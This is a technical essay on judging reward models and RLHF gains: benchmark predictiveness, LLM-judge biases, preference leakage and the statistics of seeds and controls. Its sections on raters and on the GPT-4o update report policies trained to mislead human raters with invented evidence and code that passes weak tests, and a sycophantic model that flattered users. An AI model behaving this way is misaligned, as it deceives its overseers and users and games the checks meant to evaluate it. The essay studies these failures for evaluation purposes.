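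For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint found over several training settings. This is a fair test of what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline later in training. The good reward models might have looked less alike if each had been used in a single run with fixed settings.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced policies that performed well below this level. One cause was a difference in lineage between the reward model and the policy. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, but reward models built on Llama Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu policy. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the problem. Performance also dropped, though less, when a reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference data and PPO used prompts from Tülu's preference data.

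A developer who ignored lineage could easily choose the wrong reward model. Malik and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama Instruct scores 72.8 on RewardBench 2, while their best one built on the Tülu starting policy scores 68.2. Checking RewardBench, RM-Bench or PPE Correctness as well would not help, because their scores correlate at 0.95 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores across the 17 reward models, so all four benchmarks put the models in nearly the same order. The team therefore advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than download the finished reward model.

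The lineage result comes from one policy family, and the team considered only reward models that share its tokeniser. DPO results suggest that the effect depends on the training method. In the Arena experiment, InternLM2-7B improved a Llama policy despite its different lineage, while Skywork's Llama 3.1 reward model did not improve it.

### Why best-of-N and PPO part ways

In the best-of-16 experiment, all 113 reward models scored the same responses from the same unchanged model. The formula for best-of-N sampling gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8 between the selected responses and that model. A reward model therefore only has to pick out a good response among familiar ones, which is close to what RewardBench 2 tests with its four responses per prompt. Using the same responses for every reward model also removes much of the noise from the comparison.

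During PPO, the reward model influences which responses it scores next, because its scores change the policy that generates them. Rare errors and low reward variance can therefore affect the policy far more than they affect a benchmark score. Results also vary between training runs.

A simpler possible explanation for the levelling off is that, once the reward model is good enough, the policy's abilities, the training prompts and the length of training limit the result instead. A better reward model would then help only if the developer also changed one of those.

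None of this fully explains the lineage effect. A reward model built on the policy's own starting model may represent the policy's responses in a way that keeps its scores reliable for longer, but the experiments did not test this. DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, is closer to best-of-N than to PPO. The reward model scored 16 responses from the starting policy and none from the trained policy, so the experiment could not show how reliable the reward models would have been under PPO.

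### Two claims of better prediction

*Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with policy results than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks. The comparison uses six reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. An LLM judge scored the responses using each user's criteria.

| Reward model | Average benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
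|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The benchmark correctly puts InternLM2-7B first. But the reward model with by far the lowest accuracy came second under both best-of-16 and PPO, and was almost level with the winner after PPO. The rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Swapping the ranks of the 1B and 3B Skywork models, which are a tenth of a point apart in accuracy, would lower the PPO correlation from 0.37 to 0.26.

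The team's strongest figure is an NDCG score of at least 0.92, on a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. With six models, placing the best one first earns two thirds of the maximum by itself, so this score is not conclusive. The published confidence intervals show how precisely the benchmark measures each reward model's accuracy over hundreds of pairs, but not how well those accuracies predict the performance of the six trained policies.

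The PPO runs also look unstable. The team set the KL penalty to zero, and two of the six policies ended up below the untrained policy's average of 0.136. The policy trained with Skywork's 8B model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two domains. The ranking may reflect which runs happened to collapse as much as how well each reward model captures users' preferences.

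Zhou and colleagues make a similar claim for counselling. Their benchmark, PRMB, covers cognitive behavioural therapy over six sessions and treats a real or simulated counsellor's reply as the right answer. They had four language models write 16 replies to each new prompt, let each reward model choose one, and measured how similar its text was to the counsellor's reply. Reward models' PRMB scores had a rank correlation of 0.700 with this similarity (p ≈ 0.036), compared with 0.633 for their RewardBench 2 scores (p ≈ 0.067).

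These correlations appear to rest on nine reward models. The leaderboard lists nine conventional reward models besides the language models acting as judges, and a sample of nine reproduces both p-values. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ models is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For PRMB, artanh 0.700 is 0.867 and the margin is 1.96/√6, or 0.800. Converting 0.067 and 1.667 back gives an interval from 0.07 to 0.93. The same calculation for the other studies shows how much the number of reward models matters:

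| Benchmark and use | Correlation | Reward models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 on public tests | 0.87 | 113 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| PPE Preference, DPO | 0.77 | 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| PRMB, best-of-16 in counselling | 0.70 | 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 in counselling | 0.63 | 9 | −0.05 to 0.91 |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, best-of-16 | 0.26 | 6 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
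| *Personalized RewardBench*, PPO | 0.37 | 6 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The calculation treats the reward models as independent, although many share training data or a base model, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The table omits Wen and colleagues' figures because their 90 combinations reuse the same ten models.

PRMB's correlation (0.70) is probably above zero, but the data give no good reason to prefer PRMB to RewardBench 2 (0.63). Only PRMB's p-value is below 0.05, but that doesn't make the difference between the two correlations significant. Detecting a difference this small would take about 530 reward models in each of two separate samples. Zhou and colleagues tested both benchmarks on the same models, which requires fewer, but still far more than the nine they used.

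The outcome measure also favours PRMB, because it rewards similarity to counsellors' replies, which are PRMB's right answers. RewardBench 2 came close without that advantage. The two benchmarks still rank individual reward models very differently. Skywork's second-generation Llama model leads RewardBench 2 but comes eighth of the nine on PRMB. Because the experiment used only best-of-16, it gives no evidence about policies trained with these reward models.

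### Ruling out and choosing

The studies support using a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but not to choose among good ones for a particular policy. The best evidence comes from Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, where low scores went with poor policies, but differences among scores above about 50 mattered little. That threshold was found using RewardBench 2 and one Tülu policy, so it may not apply to other set-ups. InternLM2-1.8B's success is a reason to avoid strict cut-offs, although that result comes from a weak policy and unstable training.

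For best-of-N sampling, a developer can rely more on the benchmark, especially the domain closest to the intended use. For PPO, the developer should first rule out reward models that score badly on relevant benchmarks, then favour those that share the policy's starting model and training prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own responses can narrow the list further. Each remaining candidate needs a trial training run, ideally with more than one seed.

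The same limits apply to published gains. If a new reward model raises the RewardBench 2 score from 60 to 66, best-of-N results will probably improve, but Malik and colleagues' evidence suggests that a policy trained with PPO may not.

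## Who scores the trained policy, and what the scorer rewards

A trial training run shows which reward model is better only if the test of the resulting policy is sound. For open-ended prompts, developers usually use an LLM judge, which either grades the policy's answers or picks the better answer in a comparison.

### How verdicts become a score

In Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard, the judge compares two answers to the same question, one from the policy and one from a fixed baseline model. The score is essentially the share of comparisons the policy wins. In MT-Bench, the judge grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and the score is the average grade. A win rate therefore depends on the baseline and the judge as well as the policy, and scores from runs with different judges or baselines aren't comparable.

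The judges also work from different instructions, which Wang and colleagues print in full. Arena Hard's judge has to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. It then considers whether the responses are helpful, relevant and concise, and chooses among five verdicts, ranging from the first response being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better", with a tie in the middle. Alpaca Eval's judge gets no list of criteria and can't declare a tie. It gives a short explanation and names the output that is best "from a human perspective".

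Each benchmark also has a corrected score, which removes the estimated effect of length (Alpaca Eval) or of length and formatting (Arena Hard), much like the style control described earlier.

Chatbot rankings based on Arena Hard's 500 questions match those of LMArena visitors on hard prompts almost exactly, and *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.967. This is good evidence that Arena Hard's judge can order chatbots of very different quality, but weaker evidence that it can tell apart two versions of the same policy, as a developer with a new reward model needs it to do.

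To build an in-house test on this pattern, a developer collects prompts from its own field, stores a baseline answer to each, writes instructions for a judge and counts the wins over the baseline. Wang and colleagues use five in-house tests of this kind, but do not name the judge or the baseline where they report the results. If the judge's instructions repeat the guidelines behind the preference labels, the reward model has in effect learned the judge's scoring criteria.

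### The effect of a shared taste

A small model shows what a shared taste does to a comparison. Suppose that training changes a policy's quality by $q$ and some matter of style, such as length, by $s$. The reward model values the change at $q + as$ and the judge at $q + bs$, where $a$ and $b$ are their tastes for the style. The policy can only move a limited distance from its starting point, say $q^2 + s^2 = 1$. It goes in the direction that the reward model values most, which gives

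$$q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}, \qquad s = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}, \qquad \text{judged gain} = q + bs = \frac{1+ab}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}$$

Quality is highest when the reward model has no taste for the style ($a = 0$). The judged gain is highest when $a = b$, that is, when the reward model has exactly the judge's taste. With a judge that somewhat likes length ($b = 0.75$):

| Reward model | True gain in quality | Change in length | Gain according to the judge |
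|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to length | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Likes length as the judge does | 0.80 | +0.60 | 1.25 |
| Dislikes length equally strongly | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.35 |

A developer who switched from the first reward model to the second would report a 25% larger gain for a policy that had improved 20% less. The second and third reward models produce equally good policies, but the judge scores those policies very differently. If users like longer answers, part of the extra score for the second model's policy is deserved.

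### One reward model, two judges

In Wang and colleagues' best-of-256 experiment, described earlier, two benchmarks disagreed in this way about when to stop training the 72-billion-parameter reward model. Its Alpaca Eval score peaked after training on 4% of the 15 million pairs, while its Arena Hard score peaked after two thirds of them.

A comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model supports length as the explanation. The larger model chose shorter responses. Alpaca Eval's uncorrected scores followed length so closely that they barely separated the two models, and the larger model led only after the team corrected for length. On Arena Hard, whose instructions specify concision, the larger model led clearly with or without the correction.

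Wang and colleagues also point to the reasoning that Arena Hard's judge does before its verdict. They inferred both explanations from the instructions, but the benchmarks also differ in their questions. Running one benchmark's questions with the other's instructions would test these explanations directly.

The same disagreement turns up after fine-tuning. Here the team trained reward models on RLHFlow's 800,000 preference pairs, with and without forum training first, and had each choose among 64 responses:

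| Score | 7B, without → with forum training | 72B, without → with forum training |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 72.4 → 74.6 | 90.4 → 90.8 |
| Alpaca Eval | 53.2 → 51.0 | 65.5 → 66.3 |
| Alpaca Eval, corrected for length | 46.2 → 46.3 | 57.0 → 55.6 |

With the correction, the smaller model's 2.3-point loss becomes no change, and the larger model's 0.8-point gain becomes a 1.4-point loss. With fine-tuning on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs instead, forum training raised the smaller model's results on all three measures, by 4.4, 2.6 and 2.2 points. That gain is easier to believe because it appeared with both judges, which differ in how much they favour length.

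### Judges that prefer their own writing

A model's preference for its own writing is less visible than a preference for length, which is easy to measure. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. If two models agreed about quality, each model's confidence in its own summaries over the other's would add up to 1. The sum was higher for every pair of models, so they disagreed in their own favour.

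The order of the two summaries also affected the judgments. When the researchers swapped it, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. They averaged over both orders, which any test with an LLM judge should do.

The team suspected that the models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and their self-preference rose as they got better at recognising their own summaries. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. When the researchers labelled the summaries with the wrong authors, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one dataset, but the labels had no clear effect on the other.

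A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that this explains much of the self-preference of capable models. Harmful self-preference persists on questions the judge gets wrong, and stronger models, though they make fewer errors, show more of it when they do err. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduces harmful self-preference.

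*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that even this harmful part needs a baseline, because a judge that can't solve a problem will also be fooled by other models' wrong answers. It compares how strongly the judge favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If a judge prefers its own wrong answers to correct ones 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answers 35% of the time, only 5 percentage points are due to self-preference and the other 35 are due to the difficulty of the problems.

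Developers can avoid strict self-preference by not letting a model judge its own output, but it is harder to avoid bias towards related or similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines panels of judges that never score their own output. It cites recent findings that judges favour models that behave like them, and that they favour models from their own family even when following a rubric.

### Preference leakage

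A judge's taste can also reach a policy through its training data. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate the answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another on Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval. Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $\bar W_i$ for the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The leakage score for two models is

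$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right]$$

If each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 38%, the score is 24%. That is close to what the team found for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students. Varying the relation between the judge and the model that produced the training data, and the way the student learned, gave these averages over both benchmarks:

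| Source of the training data | How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | Imitating answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | Imitating answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | Imitating answers | 8.9% |
| A model from a later series than the judge's | Imitating answers | 2.8% |
| The judge itself | DPO on the judge's preferences | 5.2% |
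| The judge itself | Four examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

Weaker judges may partly explain the fall from 8.9% to 2.8%. The older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, probably give noisier verdicts, which pull all win rates towards 50% and so shrink the score.

The DPO row is the closest comparison for reward models, because there the large model supplied only preferences between the student's own responses. A gap of about 5 points between a related and an unrelated judge is as large as many published gains. Li and colleagues did not train a reward model or use reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown. The effect would also largely cancel out in a comparison between the old and new reward models if both had learned the same amount from models related to the judge.

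In the main experiment, all the large scores for imitation, from 16% to 28%, involved Gemini. The scores between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were −0.1% and 1.7%. Either those two models have similar preferences, although they come from different companies, or Gemini's preferences are unusual. A judge from another company is therefore not necessarily independent.

Smaller students showed more leakage than larger ones. When the team mixed in human-written answers or answers from other models, leakage fell with the share of synthetic data, but they found no safe threshold for that share. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing.

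Style accounts for part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove traces of style while keeping the content, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between the GPT and Gemini students, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between the Llama and Gemini students. Judges can't be relied on to notice the connection. They did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, whereas a small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82% of the time.

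The main experiment shows that when judges disagree, each tends to favour its own students, but it has no human labels to show which judge is right. A smaller test does use human labels, on pairs where one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4's errors favoured that model more often than the other, by 17.8 percentage points. Telling GPT-4 to be fair didn't help (the gap was 18.3 points), but adjusting its scores with a separate set of human-labelled pairs cut the gap to 7.3 points.

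### When people do the scoring

Human raters have none of these family relations, but they share weaknesses with the people whose choices trained the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy can learn to exploit these weaknesses. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answers a two-choice question about a long story and argues for its choice, and in the other it writes a program.

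For the question task, they trained policies with PPO against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest unit tests, to imitate how people check code. 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

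| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. A developer relying on human approval would have reported gains of 6 to 14 points for policies that had not improved. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time. The trained policies argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

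Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these numbers for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the set-up was flawed. The training program cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models were not given the story, so they couldn't recognise a right answer. When the policy can't find the right answer either, training can only make its answers sound more convincing. About a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut off.

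Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. The original study's first author defended not showing the reward model the story, arguing that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

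They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A narrower finding still holds: a policy whose reward does not depend on correctness can badly mislead people under time pressure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' own control experiment supports this, since policies trained on the true answers became more accurate and misled raters far less. No one has measured how much an ordinary RLHF pipeline misleads its raters, but the risk is greatest where the reward model has the least information about the facts.

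### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

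The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

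OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training and testing therefore drew partly on the same kind of feedback, so a policy that learned to please raters would probably pass. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new signal contributed relative to the other changes.

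The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had announced changes to training and to the model's system prompt. The blocking rule matters most for judging a gain, because a good average can no longer override a specific warning.

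### Checks with right answers, and their limits

Length and flattery don't affect the score from a unit test or an answer key. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, such checks showed that the trained policy had gained approval without becoming more correct. The checks have to be thorough, though. The full programming benchmark has 34 tests per problem on average, while the training reward used two. The raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with that two-test reward and at only 0.49 with the full set, so their approval tracked the two easy tests better than it tracked correctness. In one example, a program from the trained policy passed every test that the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the raters' first test.

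Wang and colleagues note that developers can now supervise most objective skills without relying much on a reward model. Rules check mathematics and code, retrieval helps to check facts, and answers can be matched against a reference where one exists. That leaves reward models mainly with subjective tasks. A program can confirm that a story has 500 words and mentions a lighthouse, but not that anyone would want to read it. Developers therefore need a reward model most for creative writing, where its preferences can also distort the result most.

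Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If judge $k$ measures a gain of $g + c + u_k$, where $g$ is the true gain, $c$ a bias that all the judges share and $u_k$ an error of its own, then the average over $K$ judges is

$$g + c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

The last term shrinks as $K$ grows, but $c$ does not. If there is no true gain, and the judges have a shared bias of 3 points and independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging nine judges' scores will give an apparent gain of about 3 points with a standard error of 1. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of judge panels and gives an example of a shared bias. LLM judges' verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

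Scorers whose biases differ are worth more than additional scorers of the same kind. In the small model above, a second judge that dislikes length as much as the first one likes it would score the three policies at 1.00, 0.35 and 1.25, and the average of the two judges would be the true quality in every row. Real biases don't cancel so neatly, but a developer can look for scorers that are likely to err in different directions:

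- a judge whose family supplied neither the preference labels nor the training responses, with its scores reported both with and without length control
- checks against right answers wherever the task allows them
- a few hundred comparisons by people who have enough time and the source material, which can also serve to correct the judge's bias
- experts who use the model freely and can report problems that no test was looking for

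Averaging the judge's scores with the careful raters' would hide their disagreements, which are the most useful information. If the policy gains 6 points under the judge and none under the careful raters, the next step is to read the answers they score differently. A few dozen are often enough to reveal a pattern, such as longer answers, a house style or a readiness to agree with the user.

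## Telling a real gain from noise, worked on one published case

Even with an unbiased scorer, repeating the whole experiment would give a slightly different result. To judge a reported gain, a reader needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce, and whether anything other than the new reward model could have caused the gain.

### Four sources of chance

A trained policy's score depends on which prompts are in the test. It also depends on the answers, which the policy samples at random, and on the judge, which may give a different verdict on the same answer. The training run matters too, because a new seed changes the order of the data, among other things, and produces a somewhat different policy.

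Suppose a developer trains $S$ policies with each of two reward models and tests them all on the same $n$ prompts, with $K$ answers to each prompt. If the errors are independent, the variance of the measured gain $\hat g$ is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \approx \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{gain}}^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{nKS}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of a policy's true score across training runs, and $\sigma_{\text{gain}}$ is the standard deviation of the true gain across prompts. The last term accounts for random variation in the answers and verdicts for a given prompt.

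Suppose there are 500 prompts and the standard deviations are 2, 15 and 35 points, in that order. With one training run per reward model and one answer per prompt, the standard error of the gain (the square root of the variance) is 3.7 points. Four answers per prompt reduce it to 3.1. Unlimited prompts and answers would still leave it at 2.8, because they don't reduce the first term. Four training runs per reward model, with one answer per prompt from each run, reduce it to 1.9.

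### The standard error of a win rate

If a policy wins a share $p$ of its comparisons on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a test were repeated many times, about 95% of the results would fall within two standard errors of the true value. A policy that wins 60% of 500 comparisons has a standard error of 2.2 points, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 64%. The standard error is smaller if the judge also awards ties or half points.

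*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training with checkable rewards on one or a few GPUs, describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions. The same checkpoint scored 55.6% on 500 questions. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is about ±16 points, which is wider than most of the differences between the checkpoints that the small test was supposed to rank.

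### What pairing gains

When both policies answer the same prompts, hard prompts tend to lower both scores and easy ones to raise both. This shared variation cancels in the difference. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations of the two policies' results across prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those results, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_0^2 + s_1^2 - 2\rho\, s_0 s_1}{n}}$$

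When the two standard deviations are about equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ cuts it by 29%, as much as doubling the number of prompts would.

For results that are simply wins or losses, only the prompts on which the two policies differ matter. Say the old policy wins on 300 of 500 prompts and the new one on 325, a gain of 5 points:

| Prompts with different results | Only the new policy wins : only the old one wins | Standard error of the gain | Gain ÷ standard error |
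|---|---|---|---|
| 235 (results unrelated) | 130 : 105 | 3.1 points | 1.6 |
| 125 | 75 : 50 | 2.2 points | 2.2 |
| 65 | 45 : 20 | 1.6 points | 3.1 |

The win rates are the same in every row, but only in the bottom two rows is the gain distinguishable from zero by the usual standard of about two standard errors. A reader who sees only the win rates can't tell which row applies. Verma recommends McNemar's test, which uses exactly these counts, or a paired bootstrap, which recomputes the gain many times on randomly redrawn prompts.

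How much pairing helps depends on how similar the policies are. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing policies that differed only in how strictly the reward tested their programs, then blended the policies' weights in different proportions to get a range of models. Neighbouring models both solved more than 80% of the hard problems that either solved, while the models furthest apart both solved about 55%. If each model solves half the problems, these overlaps correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.4, so pairing would cut the standard error by about half for neighbouring models and about a quarter for those furthest apart.

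The same experiment also shows why individual results are worth inspecting when the average hardly moves. The overall solve rate stayed nearly flat over a wide range of blends, but 47.2% of the hard problems were solved with some blends and not with others. Looser rewards led to more programs that were too slow, and stricter rewards led to more that were wrong.

### How many training runs a claim needs

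A paired test on thousands of prompts can establish that one particular policy is better than another. To attribute the difference to the reward model, a developer also has to show that it exceeds the variation between training runs. The number of runs needed per reward model follows from the standard error of a difference between two averages, $\sigma\sqrt{2/S}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level, the gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $S$ gives

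$$S \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per reward model, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes nearly 100. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Few developers could do 100 RLHF runs per reward model with a large policy, so most could not show that a 2-point gain was real at this noise level.

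But other set-ups are far less noisy. The score of one small reward model that Le and colleagues trained in their transfer experiments varied by only 0.77 points between seeds. If a policy's score varied that little, about three runs per arm would be enough to tell a 2-point gain from noise. Noise can differ greatly even within one project. Verma needed 56 runs per arm to support a claim with a model in 16-bit precision, but only about 7 with a compressed 4-bit version, whose scores varied a third as much between seeds.

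The formula can also be turned round to give the smallest gain that a given number of runs is likely to detect:

| Standard deviation between runs | 1 run per arm | 3 runs per arm | 10 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 point | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 points | 7.9 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 points | 19.8 | 11.4 | 6.3 |

These figures treat the standard deviation as known, so they are too optimistic when a developer has to estimate it from a handful of runs. With only one run per arm, the developer can't estimate it at all. Variation between checkpoints of a single run can't be used instead, because the checkpoints share a seed. Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces that variation but doesn't remove the effect of the seed.

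In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and saw almost no improvement in accuracy. They spent several weeks treating this as a problem with the training data and built five more datasets. Only after that they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. It was also well outside the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected from a test of 1,000 questions.

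Those runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the spread may not carry over to RLHF. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 28 if the scores are normally distributed. They may not be, since two runs nearly agreed and the third partly failed. The final line that the prompt asked for was missing from 41% of the answers in the third run, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. When an occasional run fails like this, an average over a few seeds mostly reflects how many failures it includes, a problem that publishing each run's score avoids.

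### Controls

Repeated runs can show that a gain is not due to chance, but not what caused it. A new reward model often comes with more training data, more computation and more attention from its developers, so a fair comparison requires giving the old one the same. Tuning effort is easy to overlook. If the developer tries five settings with the new reward model and keeps the best, but tries only one with the old, the new model's score rises by about 1.2 standard errors on average from selection alone.

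Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, show how controls can separate an apparent gain into its parts. They fine-tuned a model that can zoom into images and run code, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. They tested whether selecting the right fine-tuning examples would improve the final policy. All versions had roughly the same amount of fine-tuning text and the same reinforcement learning.

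| Fine-tuning examples | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.24% |
| 320 chosen at random, repeated more often | 66.67% |
| 320 chosen at random, but matched to the selected set in source, tools, number of tool calls and length | 68.39% |
| 320 selected for long reasoning before each tool call | 69.75% |

Based on the controls in the two middle rows, repeating a smaller set accounts for 0.4 points of the 3.5-point gain and the mix of examples for 1.7, which leaves 1.4 for the reasoning itself. Without those rows, the whole gain would seem to come from the selection rule. The remaining 1.4 points could be noise. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 1.4 points from that source alone.

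Comparisons that use RLHF must also control for how far the policy has moved. Doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect on the RLHF objective as halving the KL coefficient, so the policy moves further even though the ranking of responses hasn't changed. GRPO removes most of this difference in scale, but two reward models can still move a policy at different speeds. Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves show that true quality first rises with KL divergence and may then fall. A new reward model can therefore look better just because the old one's policy stopped too early or went too far. Plotting both policies' scores against KL divergence throughout training shows whether the new reward model leads at equal distances. It also shows whether the new model can safely take the policy further, which is an advantage in its own right.

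The last control replaces the reward with random numbers. A policy may improve during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures, and developers can measure that improvement by training with a random reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this check after their accuracy results were uninformative. Reinforcement learning with the real reward cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while a random reward left it about the same. That is good evidence that the real reward caused the change. For a learned reward model, a developer could shuffle its scores among the responses to each prompt. GRPO would then receive the same spread of scores, but they would carry no information about quality.

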